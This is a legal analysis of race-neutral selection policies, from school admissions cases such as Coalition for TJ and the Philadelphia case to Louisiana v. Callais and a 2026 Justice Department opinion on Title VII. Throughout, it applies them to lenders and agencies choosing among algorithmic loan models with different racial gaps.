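The elected Fairfax County School Board sets the admissions rules for Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology (TJ), a selective public school in northern Virginia. *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a ruling by the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, describes the old and new admissions systems.

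Until 2020, applicants paid a $100 fee, needed a 3.0 grade average and a course in algebra, and took three standardized tests. The highest scorers then wrote essays and submitted two teacher recommendations, and staff reviewed their whole files.

In the fall of 2020 the board dropped the fee, the tests and the recommendations, and raised the minimum grade average to 3.5. Each public middle school in the area got seats equal to 1.5% of its eighth grade, so a school with 400 eighth graders got six. Each school's strongest applicants filled its seats, and everyone else competed for about 100 remaining seats. Staff judged applicants on grades, a problem-solving essay, a sheet describing their skills, and four "experience factors", which favored students who qualified for free or cheaper school meals, were learning English, received special education or attended a middle school that had sent few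 students to TJ. Staff saw each applicant's number but not their name or race.

Officials had talked openly about race. In June 2020, soon after the police killing of George Floyd, the district revealed that TJ had offered places to ten or fewer Black students. The principal wrote that if TJ's demographics matched the district's, it would have 180 Black and 460 Hispanic students. In October the board resolved that TJ's annual report to the state should give the school's goal as having its "demographics represent the NOVA region" (Northern Virginia). But when the board adopted the new policy in December, it barred the school from seeking any "specific racial or ethnic mix, balance or targets".

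The superintendent had first proposed a lottery, with projections showing that the Asian American share of offers would fall by 19 percentage points. The board voted the lottery down. Staff made no projection for the policy the board adopted, because they had no way to model a review of whole files. The Asian American share fell by 19 points anyway:

| | Share of offers, 2020 | Share of offers, 2021 | Share of applicants, 2021 | Selection rate, 2020 | Selection rate, 2021 |
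|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian American | 73% | 54.4% | 48.6% | 24.9% | 17.7% |
| White | 17.7% | 22.4% | 23.9% | 14.5% | 14.9% |
| Hispanic | 3.3% | 11.3% | 11.0% | 7.7% | 16.3% |
| Black | Under 3% | 7% | 10% | 5% | 11.2% |

(The court's majority put the Black share of offers in 2021 at 7.9%, but all the groups' shares then add up to more than 100%. The table uses the dissenting judge's figure.)

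After the change, TJ made 64 more offers overall than the year before, but 56 fewer to Asian American students. Offers to low-income Asian American students, however, rose from 1 to 51.

A group of parents, the Coalition for TJ, sued in March 2021. In February 2022, a judge ruled for the parents without a trial and barred the policy. The Fourth Circuit let the board keep using the policy during the appeal. In May 2023, five weeks before the Harvard ruling, the appeals court reversed the judge's decision 2–1.

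### "Because of" and "in spite of"

The Supreme Court worked out how to judge neutral rules in three cases from the 1970s. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants failed a police department's written test at four times the rate of white applicants. The Court held that unequal results alone do not violate the Constitution, so challengers must also prove a discriminatory purpose.

*Arlington Heights* (1977), about a Chicago suburb that refused to rezone land for low-income housing, explains how to prove a racial motive. Race must have been "a motivating factor" in the decision, but it need not have been the only or main one. Judges can infer a racial motive from a decision's effects, its history, unusual procedures and what officials said at the time. A government that had such a motive can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without it. Fairfax never tried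 to prove this. A lender that chose between two equally accurate models by their racial gaps would struggle to prove it, unless it had some other reason to prefer Model B, such as lower running costs.

The distinction between "because of" and "in spite of" comes from the third case, *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans preference for state jobs, and more than 98% of its veterans were men. Legislators knew the preference would shut out women. The Court upheld it because the legislators had wanted to help veterans and had only accepted the effect on women.

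The two judges in the Fourth Circuit majority thought *Feeney* protected the Fairfax board. Even if the board wanted more Black and Hispanic students and could foresee that fewer Asian American students would get in, that did not mean it wanted to admit fewer Asian American students. Judge Rushing replied in dissent that the board wanted TJ's student body to resemble the region, and that it could achieve this only by admitting fewer Asian American students, because they were the only group with more places than that goal allowed.

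Her best evidence was the way the board divided the seats. Half of the 2020 offers had gone to students at six middle schools, and 84% of those offers went to Asian American students. The six schools had selective programs that drew gifted children from other neighborhoods. The board could have spread seats across the county by counting each child toward the school nearest home. Instead, it counted children at the schools they attended, after staff had warned that this would disadvantage the six schools. The majority answered that Asian American students made up about the same share of those six schools as of other county middle schools. That answer is weak because the relevant group is the students who applied to TJ from the six schools, and most of them were Asian American.

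The board members' text messages are less persuasive. Two members agreed that there was "an anti [A]sian feel underlying some of this", but they were largely criticizing the superintendent and the lottery that the board later rejected.

A lender can create a similar problem by telling a computer to minimize the racial gap. Suppose Model D approves 300 white and 140 Black applicants, for selection rates of 50% and 35%. Its gap is 15 percentage points, compared with 25 under Model A, but only because it refuses 60 more white applicants. It approves no more Black applicants than A does. A lender that prefers D for its smaller gap has counted those refusals as an improvement, which comes close to acting because of them. It would be safer to have the computer look for the most Black approvals at a given level of accuracy, because under that instruction a refusal never counts as an improvement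 in itself. If the number of loans is fixed, both instructions lead to the same model until the gap closes.

### Worse than whom, or worse than when?

The Fourth Circuit required the parents to prove harm as well as purpose, and the judges disagreed about what counts as harm. The majority compared each group's share of offers with its share of applicants. Asian American students made up 48.6% of applicants and received 54.4% of offers, and their selection rate was higher than any other group's. The majority therefore found no harm, which was enough to decide the case. It rejected a comparison with earlier years because that would turn the old results into an "immutable quota".

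Judge Rushing compared the new policy with the old one. She pointed out that under the majority's test, a legislature could openly set out to cut a group's selection rate from 90% to 30%, as long as no other group had a rate above 30%.

The Supreme Court refused to hear the parents' appeal in February 2024, which set no precedent. Justice Alito (2024) dissented in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*, joined by Justice Thomas, and the Justice Department has since relied on the dissent in an opinion about hiring tests. Alito imagined a high school where 85% of students are white and 10 of the 12 basketball players are Black. The principal complains that the team has too many Black players, and the coach finds a neutral pretext for dropping five of them. Black students would still hold 42% of the places, so under the Fourth Circuit's test they would have suffered no harm.

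Alito's example is persuasive about harm, but it is an easy case because the principal states the motive in an email. The worry about an immutable quota is also overstated. A before-and-after comparison does not threaten a school that changes its rules for nonracial reasons, because challengers must still prove a racial purpose.

Comparing years has a practical flaw, because the applicants change too. Nearly 1,000 more students applied to TJ under the new rules, and the overall selection rate fell from about 19% to about 16%. The larger pool therefore explains some of the fall in the Asian American rate, but it can't explain all of it, because the rates for white, Black and Hispanic applicants rose.

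### Boston, New York and Philadelphia

Boston's three exam schools suspended their entrance exam during the pandemic and awarded most seats by grades within each zip code. Parents of white and Asian American students sued. The First Circuit, which covers most of New England, ruled for the city in December 2023 on much the same reasoning as the Fourth. Hardiman (2026) recounts in *Sargent v. School District of Philadelphia* that the First Circuit accepted that officials expected the plan to reduce the white and Asian American shares. It found no harm because both groups still held far more than their proportional share of places. The Supreme Court declined to hear that case too, in December 2024. Alito and Thomas dissented again, and Justice Gorsuch wrote that he shared many of their concerns.

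The Second Circuit took a different view in September 2024. New York City had reserved more seats at its specialized high schools for students from poorer communities, based on the community's overall poverty rather than each family's income. The court held that if the city adopted the policy for a discriminatory purpose, an injury to one student can be enough, even if the student's racial group does no worse overall.

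On February 2, 2026, the Third Circuit joined the Second Circuit in the Philadelphia case. Hardiman, who wrote the opinion, describes a larger change than TJ's. Four selective high schools had chosen students by grades, attendance and, depending on the school, interviews, letters or writing samples. The new system set common minimum standards and automatically admitted applicants who met them and lived in any of six zip codes. Other qualified applicants entered a lottery. In five of the six zip codes, most residents were Black or Hispanic. Asian Americans made up between 1.15% and 5.7% of each zip code's population, but 10% of the district.

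The school board had also set a goal of raising the Black and Hispanic share of eighth graders who qualified for selective schools from 33.8% to at least 52%, to bring it closer to their share of the population. The official whose office picked the zip codes swore that the office had looked only at how few students each one had been sending to the four schools. Hardiman thought this explained how the district chose the zip codes but not why it wanted a zip-code preference. The same distinction would apply to a lender that chose Model B, because its formula selects borrowers without using race but the memo comparing racial gaps shows why the lender adopted that formula.

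The Third Circuit held that a jury or judge could reasonably find both discriminatory purpose and harm, and sent the case back to the trial court without finding that Philadelphia had discriminated. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the school board would consider a $650,000 settlement with three parents.

### Model B under each test

If the state housing agency from the first example switched from Model A to Model B, white applicants would suffer no harm under the Fourth Circuit's test, because they are 60% of the applicants and would get 66% of the loans. A search for a less discriminatory algorithm can fail this test at white applicants' expense only if it raises the Black selection rate above the white one.

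Under the before-and-after test, the same switch harms white applicants, because their selection rate falls from 60% to 55% while the Black rate rises from 35% to 42.5%. With a fixed number of loans, almost any successful search would have this result. The harm requirement would then give developers little protection, and the outcome of a legal challenge would depend almost entirely on their purpose.

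Hardiman allowed that a tiny or statistically insignificant change might not count as harm. If the agency compared 600 white applicants one year with 600 others the next, a fall from 60% to 55% would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. If it ran both models on the same 600 people, chance differences between the two groups could not explain the fall. Its records would list at least 30 white applicants whom A approved and B refused, and under the Second Circuit's test any one of them could satisfy the harm requirement.

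A new lender has no existing model to compare against. If it built models A and B on the same day and chose B, someone would have to decide whether A was a rule it abandoned or just a draft. The school cases give no guidance on this, because each district already had a policy in force.

The appeals courts also disagree about what counts as a discriminatory purpose, and that disagreement may matter more to developers. The Fourth Circuit asked whether officials meant to "inflict adverse effects" on a group, while Hardiman asked whether they acted at least partly "to benefit or burden" one. An agency that picked B to help Black applicants has a good defense under the Fourth Circuit's test but has conceded a discriminatory purpose under Hardiman's.

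### The case before the Supreme Court

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court took up *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, which concerns admissions at four selective middle schools in Maryland. The county fills seats by lottery from among the top students at each elementary school. Mark and Orellana Hernandez (2026) write in *Supreme Court to hear case challenging admissions criteria* that the county adopted this system during the pandemic, while reworking its standards after a 2016 report found large racial and economic disparities in its advanced programs.

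The lower courts dismissed the suit because Asian American students were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants. The Justices will decide whether a group that says a neutral policy targeted it must show disproportionate harm, according to Balingit's (2026) Associated Press story, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*. They had not ruled by early December 2026. The decision could soon affect other districts, including New York, where education experts think it could sharply narrow the city's options, Sundaram (2026) reports in *Supreme Court case could affect admissions reforms for NYC specialized schools*.

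Three Justices have already criticized the Fourth Circuit's view of harm, so the parents have reason to be optimistic. But a ruling for them on harm alone would not settle whether wanting to admit more Black and Hispanic students is a discriminatory purpose.

### General measures with a racial aim

The best support for pursuing racial diversity through neutral admissions rules is Justice Kennedy's separate opinion in *Parents Involved* (2007). The Court struck down plans in Seattle and Louisville that used individual students' race to assign them to public schools. Kennedy supplied the fifth vote, but he wrote that districts could pursue diversity through general measures. They could choose sites for new schools and draw attendance zones with the racial make-up of neighborhoods in mind, and track enrollment and performance by race. He thought such measures were unlikely to trigger strict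 scrutiny because they do not treat any student differently according to race.

By that reasoning, a lender may measure its models' results by race and choose a general formula partly because of those results. Judge Heytens, concurring in the Fourth Circuit, wrote that courts had spent decades telling officials to try neutral means before racial ones, as several Justices did again in the Harvard case. He wrote that condemning those neutral means now would be a "judicial bait-and-switch".

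But no other Justice joined Kennedy's opinion. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for four Justices in the same case, warned that calling racial balancing "diversity" does not make it lawful. Choosing where to build a school also involves less competition than choosing its students. Hardiman relied on this difference to set aside his own court's 2011 decision upholding a suburb's redrawn school zones. He also doubted that the decision's acceptance of race-conscious policies was still good law after the Harvard ruling. Model B is a general rule, like a zoning map, but it determines who gets a limited number of loans, so it is more like selective admissions.

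In *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* (2024), the law professor Deborah Hellman tries to explain a conflict between two lines of cases. The first forbids explicit racial preferences when neutral means would work, which implies that officials may use those means. The second forbids neutral rules that officials adopt because of their effect on a racial group. When a rule openly uses race, courts treat racial benefits and burdens alike. If they did the same for neutral rules, a university that favored high class rank to admit more Black students would be acting as unlawfully as one that disfavored certain zip codes to keep them out.

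Hellman argues that this conclusion wrongly merges two separate prohibitions, one on treating people differently by race, whatever the motive, and one on acting in order to harm a group. Excluding zip codes to keep Black students out violates the second. Using class rank to bring more Black students in violates neither, because it doesn't use any student's race or aim to harm anyone. On this view, Model B is lawful, while a preference for Model D would be hard to defend.

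Her account fits *Feeney*, which uses the phrase "adverse effects". It fits the Harvard majority's zero-sum reasoning less well, since a court could use that reasoning to treat a wish to include some applicants as a wish to exclude others. In a separate essay, Hellman replies to part of this by noting that the zero-sum argument identifies a burden from a policy's effects, which the law otherwise keeps separate from intentional discrimination. She also warns that condemning every racial aim would endanger programs few people think of as discriminatory, such as universal preschool adopted to narrow racial gaps in achievement.

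### Barriers and balances

Some of the schools' changes had little to do with racial balance. Schools can't judge an applicant's ability from a $100 fee or from personal connections, which had sometimes helped unqualified students get into Philadelphia's selective schools. People may first notice barriers like these through racial data, but there is a good reason to remove them even if the racial make-up of the class stays the same. Philadelphia's 52% goal is different, because officials could meet it only by changing the racial totals.

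It is harder to tell whether TJ's entrance tests were an unnecessary barrier. In a presentation, the superintendent called them a barrier for underrepresented students, but a test that one group passes less often may still measure something the school needs. The appeals court did not decide whether the tests predicted success at TJ. New criteria can also lack evidence that they predict success. Philadelphia required a minimum score on an essay that a computer program graded for writing quality, not content. An expert in automated scoring told the city council that he knew of no research showing that those scores predicted success at the schools.

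*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) proposes a more technical way to identify needless barriers, which is to compare decision tools by how strongly their inputs stand in for race or another protected trait. Fagan gives the example of a bank that predicts default from whether applicants have changed their last name and how many joint accounts they hold. Each input appears to explain half of the variation in default. When marital status is added to the model, their explanatory power drops to zero, because they had predicted default only by revealing who was divorced. If other inputs would predict default equally well without standing in for marital status, Fagan would require the bank to use them. If the alternative is slightly less accurate, he suggests that lawmakers could cap the total "proxy power" of a model's inputs.

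This test and a comparison of selection rates can rank models differently. A model that narrows the racial gap by giving higher scores to members of a mostly Black credit union would do better on selection rates but worse on Fagan's measure. A lender that used both could show that its chosen model narrowed the gap without relying more heavily on race, but it would still need racial data, and its reason for choosing the model would still concern race. The method is also harder to apply to schools because it requires a measurable goal, such as repayment, and school boards rarely agree on one for admissions.

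Choosing Model B is therefore easier to defend as removing a needless barrier than TJ's policy is. The two loan models were equally accurate, so the lender gained nothing from Model A's larger gap. This justifies switching from A to B, but not searching for models until the selection rates reach a fixed ratio. Upstart's monitor stayed closer to removing barriers when it put accuracy ahead of raising every group's ratio to 90%.

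## Louisiana's voting map and computer-generated alternatives

Legislators who redraw voting districts face a choice much like the lender's, because software can produce many lawful maps that give racial groups different amounts of voting power. The U.S. Supreme Court discussed such software at length in *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided on April 29, 2026. By six votes to three, the Justices struck down a congressional map that Louisiana had drawn to add a second majority-Black district. The opinion does not mention loan or hiring models, so applying it to them is an argument by analogy, not a statement of current law.

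### Two maps and two lawsuits

After the 2020 census Louisiana had six seats in the House of Representatives, and about a third of its people were Black. In 2022 the legislature adopted a map with one majority-Black district. Black voters and civil rights groups sued under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which forbids voting rules that give members of a racial group "less opportunity" than other voters to elect the candidates they prefer. A federal judge found that the map probably violated Section 2 and ordered a new one with a second majority-Black district. An appeals court later lifted the order because the 2022 election had passed, but told the judge to let the state redraw the map before any trial. Legislators expected the judge to impose a map if they did not draw a new one.

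Louisiana's legislature adopted a map called SB8 in January 2024. Its new District 6 ran about 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge and took in Black neighborhoods in four cities. A group of self-described non-Black voters then sued in another federal court, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana. They argued that SB8 was a racial gerrymander, meaning a map that sorts voters into districts by race, and two of the three judges agreed in *Callais v. Landry* (2024). One state senator had testified that the legislature's fundamental aim was to create two districts where Black voters could elect their preferred candidates, and that "everything else was secondary to that discussion."

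Judge Stewart, dissenting in the same court's *Callais v. Landry* (2024), pointed out that the legislature had rejected more compact plans with two majority-Black districts. It preferred SB8 because that map protected three important Republicans: Speaker Mike Johnson, Majority Leader Steve Scalise and Representative Julia Letlow. So the legislature used race to set a requirement, then chose among the maps that met it for political reasons. A developer who trains a model under a constraint on the racial gap does something similar.

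The Court struck down SB8 despite the state's political reasons for the map. Justice Alito wrote for the majority that Louisiana "never hid the ball" about its goal of making more than half of District 6's voting-age residents Black. That racial goal triggered strict scrutiny.

### Why the court order was no defense

Louisiana defended the second district by arguing that Section 2 required it. For more than 30 years, the Supreme Court had assumed, without deciding, that complying with the Voting Rights Act could be a compelling interest. The Court now held that compliance can be a compelling interest, but only when Section 2, correctly read, requires the state to use race.

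The majority then read Section 2 more narrowly than before. Alito reasoned that the Fifteenth Amendment forbids only intentional racial discrimination in voting, so a statute that enforces it cannot forbid disparate impact alone. Challengers must now produce evidence supporting a "strong inference" that a state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. Because the challengers to the 2022 map had not done so, that map was lawful under Section 2, and Louisiana had no compelling reason to replace it with SB8.

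This is discouraging for a state agency that wants to defend Model B as compliance with disparate-impact law. A federal judge had found that Louisiana's first map was probably illegal, and an appeals court had called the judge's order valid when issued. Few developers will have such strong evidence that the law requires a change. Alito called the state's attempt to comply "understandable" but held it unconstitutional because the judge had misread the statute. An agency that relies on a civil rights statute takes the same risk that the Court will later narrow the statute. Private firms do not face strict scrutiny, and *Callais* left in place the defense that *Ricci* gives employers under Title VII. But the Justice Department has since cited *Callais* in an opinion on hiring tests.

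### Redistricting as an algorithm

To explain what Section 2 guarantees, Alito described how a computer draws a map. The mapmaker enters the number of districts and a limit on how far their populations may differ. The legislature can then add and rank other criteria, such as compact districts, whole counties, safe seats for incumbents or an advantage for one party. These criteria determine each voter's district, and so the voter's chance of electing a preferred candidate. Under Section 2, Alito wrote, a minority voter is entitled to the chance that results from the state's permitted criteria, "nothing less and nothing more".

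Challengers usually try to prove their case with a map of their own, and the Court set two conditions for such maps. Challengers may not use race as a criterion in drawing them, and the maps must meet all the state's legitimate goals as well as the state's map does. Alito reasoned that a map that can be drawn only by using race does not show what the state could lawfully have done. He thought challengers could meet both conditions because their experts can generate thousands or even millions of maps. If one of those maps would achieve all the state's goals with "greater racial balance", he wrote, challengers can easily find it.

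He also gave an example of a case that challengers would win. In it, a state's own algorithm yields numerous maps with majority-minority districts, in which members of a minority group make up most of the voters, but the state rejects all of those maps and cannot give a legitimate reason. The inference of a racial motive is then strong, and a court would not have to work out what the legislators were thinking.

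Model B is as accurate as Model A, so it would meet both conditions if its developers trained it only to predict repayment. Upstart's Model 2 would probably fail the second condition because its error score was 4.8 points worse than the baseline's. On this point, the Court's test is closer to Upstart's position than to its monitor's.

Alito's example could also help a rejected Black applicant. Suppose a lender trains 1,000 models only to predict repayment, and 200 are as accurate as Model A, 150 of them with a smaller racial gap. If the lender deploys Model A anyway and can't explain why, the applicant could argue that it wanted the larger gap. That would be a disparate-treatment claim, so the CFPB's rejection of disparate-impact claims under ECOA would not stop it. But the inference is weaker than in Alito's example, where the state eliminates every majority-minority district. Model A still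 approves 140 Black applicants, and a careless lender might not have compared the gaps. The argument also works only against lenders that generated alternatives, which gives other lenders a reason not to generate them.

### Justice Kagan's dissent

Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, objected that the majority lets a state choose goals that no challenger's map can meet. In her example, a round county in the middle of a state is one of the state's six districts. The county is 90% Black, and the other five districts are 90% white. Black residents vote mostly for Democrats and white residents mostly for Republicans. The legislature cuts the county into six slices and puts each in a different new, mostly white district, so Black voters can no longer elect anyone they prefer.

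Kagan called this the classic case of what Section 2 forbade. Under the majority's test, the state can answer that it wanted six safe Republican seats, because the Court treats partisan advantage as a race-neutral aim. Any map with a majority-Black district would not meet that goal, so the challengers would lose at the first step.

Kagan argued that Congress had already rejected a test based on motive. In 1980 the Court limited Section 2 to intentional discrimination. Two years later Congress rewrote it to cover rules that result in unequal opportunity, partly because officials can easily give neutral reasons for a racial decision. She recalled that after Reconstruction, Louisiana's voting rules had cut the number of registered Black voters from 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904. Southern states' voting rules in that period often did not mention race.

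Alito replied that challengers need only support a strong inference of discrimination, not prove intent. He also argued that where race and party overlap, challengers could use Section 2 to attack partisan maps, although the Court had held in 2019 that federal courts cannot hear claims of partisan gerrymandering. That use of Section 2 is a real problem, but he did not explain how the voters in Kagan's round county could win.

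Kagan predicted that many majority-minority districts would disappear, and by mid-May some states had enacted maps that eliminated such districts (Congressional Research Service, *Congressional Redistricting*, 2026). At the end of May, Louisiana passed a map that removed one of its majority-Black districts and favored Republicans in another seat (PBS News, *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district*, 2026). Challengers have also struggled in court. A federal judge applied *Callais* to uphold a county map in Mississippi (Democracy Docket, *Court upholds map targeting Mississippi Black voters*). In August, an appeals court sent Black voters' 2023 victory in Georgia back for reconsideration (Rice, *Citing Callais, appeals court overturns Black voters' redistricting win in Georgia*, 2026). In October, the Supreme Court sent back two Washington cases for reconsideration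 as well (Hutzler, *With Voting Rights Act gutted, Supreme Court vacates discrimination finding*, 2026).

Her objection is also a reason not to copy the majority's test into lending law. A lender as free as a state to choose its goals could insist on a particular profit margin, the same approvals as last year for existing customers, and a low rate of early repayment. Hardly any alternative would match its model on all three. Disparate-impact law gives a firm less freedom, because it requires a legitimate business justification for the practice the firm defends.

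### Generating first and comparing afterwards

For developers, the most helpful part of *Callais* is the condition that challengers draw their maps without using race. A challenger who generates 1,000 maps this way must still check each map's racial makeup to find those with another majority-Black district. Kagan objected that the majority never explains what it means to "use" race. But if checking the finished maps counted as using race, no challenger could meet the condition. The Court must therefore accept alternatives that a computer generates without using race and a person then compares by race.

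Using race to guide the search is different. Suppose a program improves a map through thousands of small random changes. A race-blind version keeps a change if the districts remain compact and equal in population. A race-guided version also requires the change to raise the Black share of District 6. Both versions could produce the same map, but under *Callais* the map would count as evidence only if the race-blind version had produced it.

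Developers' methods differ in the same way:

| Method | When racial results affect the search | Closest counterpart in redistricting |
|---|---|---|
| Train models only to predict repayment, then compare their gaps | After every model is finished | Race-blind maps that someone compares afterwards |
| Use the gaps of early models to choose settings for later ones | Between models | A steered search |
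| Penalize the racial gap during training | While the computer sets each model's weights | A map drawn with race as a criterion |

The middle method is hard to call race-blind, even though each model learns only from repayment. A cautious developer would fix the list of settings in advance, train a model with each one, discard the inaccurate models, and only then compare the racial effects of the rest. This may miss models that a search guided by racial effects would find.

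In *Callais*, the Court accepted race-blind maps as evidence that a state had done something wrong. It did not say that a state may pick one of those maps for its racial balance, so the decision does not establish that a developer may choose the model with the smallest racial gap.

The Court held that complying with Section 2 can be a compelling interest, which gives critics of Model B a further argument. A state needs a compelling interest only if strict scrutiny applies, so the holding suggests that even a state correcting a real violation is using race in a way it must justify. On that reading, a state with no violation to correct would have no justification. The best answer is that the Court was discussing states that use race to draw district lines, as Louisiana did, and did not consider a state that generates maps without race and then picks one.

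Alito's broadest language also favors the critics. He wrote that letting race play "any part" in government decisions departs from the constitutional rule that applies in almost every other context. Read literally, that would rule out a state agency's choice of Model B, because the racial gap played a part in it. This supports the broad reading of *Students for Fair Admissions*, under which an institution may not choose even a neutral rule for a racial reason.

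But Alito was describing the general rule in a case where the state had admitted its racial goal, and he did not define what counts as playing a part. He also did not discuss *Feeney*'s distinction between acting because of a harmful effect and acting in spite of it. Kagan noted that the opinion's only Fourteenth Amendment holding, that race-based district lines require a compelling interest, was an old one, and that all of the new law concerned Section 2. Her description fits the opinion well, though courts may still quote "any part" in other cases.

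Voting maps also differ from loan models. Louisiana put people in District 6 because of the racial make-up of their neighborhoods, while Model B does not score anyone by race. A lender can test its models against repayment, but there is no correct voting map to compare the state's choice with.

### What thousands of alternatives can prove

Computer-generated maps also served as evidence against Louisiana at trial. Stephen Voss, a political scientist who testified for the challengers, generated tens of thousands of maps, some with race as a criterion and some without. None had two Democratic districts. He also found that SB8's districts were unusually sprawling. One common measure of compactness is

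4π × area ÷ perimeter²,

which gives a circle a score of 1 and a square 0.79. Another of the challengers' experts put District 6 at 0.05. Voss concluded that race was the main explanation for SB8's shape.

Cory McCartan, an expert for the map's defenders, objected that Voss's program left out criteria that real mapmakers use, such as protecting incumbents. The judges in the Western District of Louisiana were not persuaded. McCartan had not run any simulations for the case, and in his earlier research, at most 10 of 5,000 simulated Louisiana maps had a second Democratic seat. He also could not say that protecting incumbents would have produced a second majority-Black district.

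His objection deserved more weight. Simulations can show that a map is unusual under the criteria in the program, but they can't identify which missing criterion made it unusual. Voss's race-conscious simulations did not produce two Democratic districts either. The legislators' statements were much better evidence of a racial goal. For the same reason, a white applicant who sued over Model B would learn more from the lender's memo than from evidence that few race-blind models have such a small gap.

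Three years before *Callais*, the U.S. Supreme Court was more cautious about simulations. *Allen v. Milligan* (2023) concerned Alabama, where one of seven districts was majority-Black. Black voters offered eleven maps with two such districts. Alabama wanted courts to compare its map with the average of a huge set of race-blind maps. It pointed out that Moon Duchin, one of the voters' experts, had generated two million race-blind maps, none with two majority-Black districts. None of the 30,000 generated by Kosuke Imai, another of their experts, had two either.

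The Court rejected Alabama's test, 5–4. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Duchin's maps relied on old census data and that neither set followed all the usual districting criteria. Different choices would also change the average, since researchers have dozens of competing measures of compactness alone. Alabama has at least a trillion trillion possible maps, so Roberts thought two million was "not many maps at all".

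That last argument mixes up how common a kind of map is with whether it exists. If the two million maps were a true random sample, finding none with two majority-Black districts would show, with 95% confidence, that such maps make up less than about

3 ÷ 2,000,000 = 1.5 in a million

of the total. They would be rare, but among a trillion trillion maps there could still be more than a billion billion of them. Real programs do not draw perfectly random samples, so even the claim about rarity needs care.

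How rarely a result appears among computer-generated alternatives matters for judging whether race explains a decision. Whether a fairer alternative was available depends on whether one exists, even if it is rare. If a lender trains 1,000 models without finding one with a smaller racial gap, it has learned that its method seldom produces such a model, but it has not shown that none exists.

In *Allen*, Roberts doubted that the right to vote should depend on costly simulations that only a few university researchers could run. In *Callais*, Alito wrote that challengers can almost always produce a suitable alternative map if one exists. Better computers may explain part of this change, but people must still choose among competing measures and criteria.

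### Awareness and predominance after *Callais*

*Allen* also contains a more permissive rule about race. Roberts wrote that mapmakers may be aware of race but usually may not be motivated by it, and he drew the line "between consciousness and predominance". One sign of predominance is that a mapmaker considers neutral criteria only after making the racial decision. Bill Cooper, another of the voters' experts, had drawn maps to show that a second majority-Black district was possible, but said he gave equal weight to compactness and other neutral criteria. Roberts found this approach acceptable. Only three other Justices joined this part of his opinion; Justice Kavanaugh, who supplied the fifth vote in the case, did not.

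The lender that chose Model B compared racial gaps only between equally accurate models. This put the neutral criterion, accuracy, ahead of race, which helps the lender under Roberts's rule. But Roberts also wrote that race may predominate when it is "the overriding reason for choosing one map over others", and the lender preferred B to A only because of the racial gap.

Alito said in *Callais* that the Court was not overruling *Allen*, which he described as a decision about Alabama's proposed test. But his first condition rules out maps like Cooper's, because challengers can no longer rely on a map if they used race to draw it, even if they gave race no more weight than compactness.

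Mapmakers may still be aware of race. Alito repeated the Court's earlier statement that a state may draw a partisan map even if it knows that its most loyal Democrats are Black. Whether the predominance rule survives is less clear. Alito called it one of the "problems" in the case law and applied strict scrutiny to SB8 without deciding whether race had outweighed politics, but he did not say that the rule was gone.

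A public agency can therefore still measure its models' racial effects. But *Allen* offers little protection if the agency chooses a model because of those effects, since the predominance rule is an exception for voting maps and the Court now doubts the rule even for maps.

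## The Justice Department's 2026 opinion on hiring tests

Six weeks after *Callais*, the Justice Department applied that decision's reasoning to hiring. In February, Andrea Lucas, chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, had asked whether the statute's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional as the agency interprets them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on what the law requires, replied on June 9 in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It concluded that the provisions are unconstitutional under the EEOC's interpretation.

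The Justice Department's 2026 opinion discusses aptitude tests and background checks, not algorithms. But it states that an employer discriminates if it adopts a neutral practice to alter racial balance, and that description fits an employer that picks Model B for its smaller gap.

### From liability to racial decisions

The office starts with a point the Supreme Court settled in the 1970s, that a neutral law does not violate the Constitution merely because it affects one race more than another. The Constitution therefore doesn't require disparate-impact liability. The office argues that it doesn't allow the EEOC's version either, for these reasons:

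1. Nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some protected group.
2. Employers who fear lawsuits over those impacts will watch their racial results and change their practices to improve them.
3. An employer that changes a practice for that reason discriminates by race, even if the new practice is neutral.
4. The government may not push private employers into racial discrimination that it could not practice itself.

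The third step matters most for developers. The office writes that neutral actions "motivated by the purpose of altering racial balance" are intentional discrimination against members of the group who are "balanced down". Suppose the lender were an employer choosing between Models A and B, with 500 jobs in place of 500 loans and good work in place of repayment. B selects 30 fewer white applicants than A, so white applicants are the group balanced down. In the office's view, an employer that picked B because its racial gap was smaller would have discriminated against them, even though B applies the same formula to everyone.

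The second step is a prediction about employers, and the office offers little evidence for it. Its main example is New Haven's firefighter exam, but New Haven lost that case. Title VII therefore already penalizes an employer that acts on race without good evidence that it would otherwise be liable. The office replies in a footnote that the law puts pressure on employers even where they would not be liable. That is plausible, but the pressure may be weak. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026), an essay for the *Stanford Law Review Online*, notes that there are now few disparate-impact cases.

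The office also objects to testing for disparate impact. The EEOC and other agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. The guidelines require an employer whose hiring test has an adverse impact to validate the test, which means showing in a formal study that it measures or predicts job performance. A study that compares test scores with later performance has 34 "essential" documentation requirements. An employer whose test has no adverse impact is exempt. But the office points out that an employer often can't know whether it is exempt until it has compared its results by race. So the guidelines end up "injecting racial considerations into the evaluation of nearly all employment practices".

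For a developer, that comparison is the table of selection rates by race. The office criticizes the guidelines for making employers produce this table, but does not claim that producing it is itself discrimination. It also accepts racial statistics as evidence in suits over intentional discrimination, and no one could produce those statistics without making the same comparison.

### Three limits on disparate-impact claims

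The office narrowed Title VII's disparate-impact provisions in three ways but did not conclude that they are void. It relied on the principle that lawyers should read a statute to avoid constitutional doubt where they fairly can.

Title VII requires an employer to "demonstrate" that a practice with a disparate impact is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Under the Justice Department's 2026 opinion, the practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and racial diversity does not count as one. The opinion presumes that background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are job-related.

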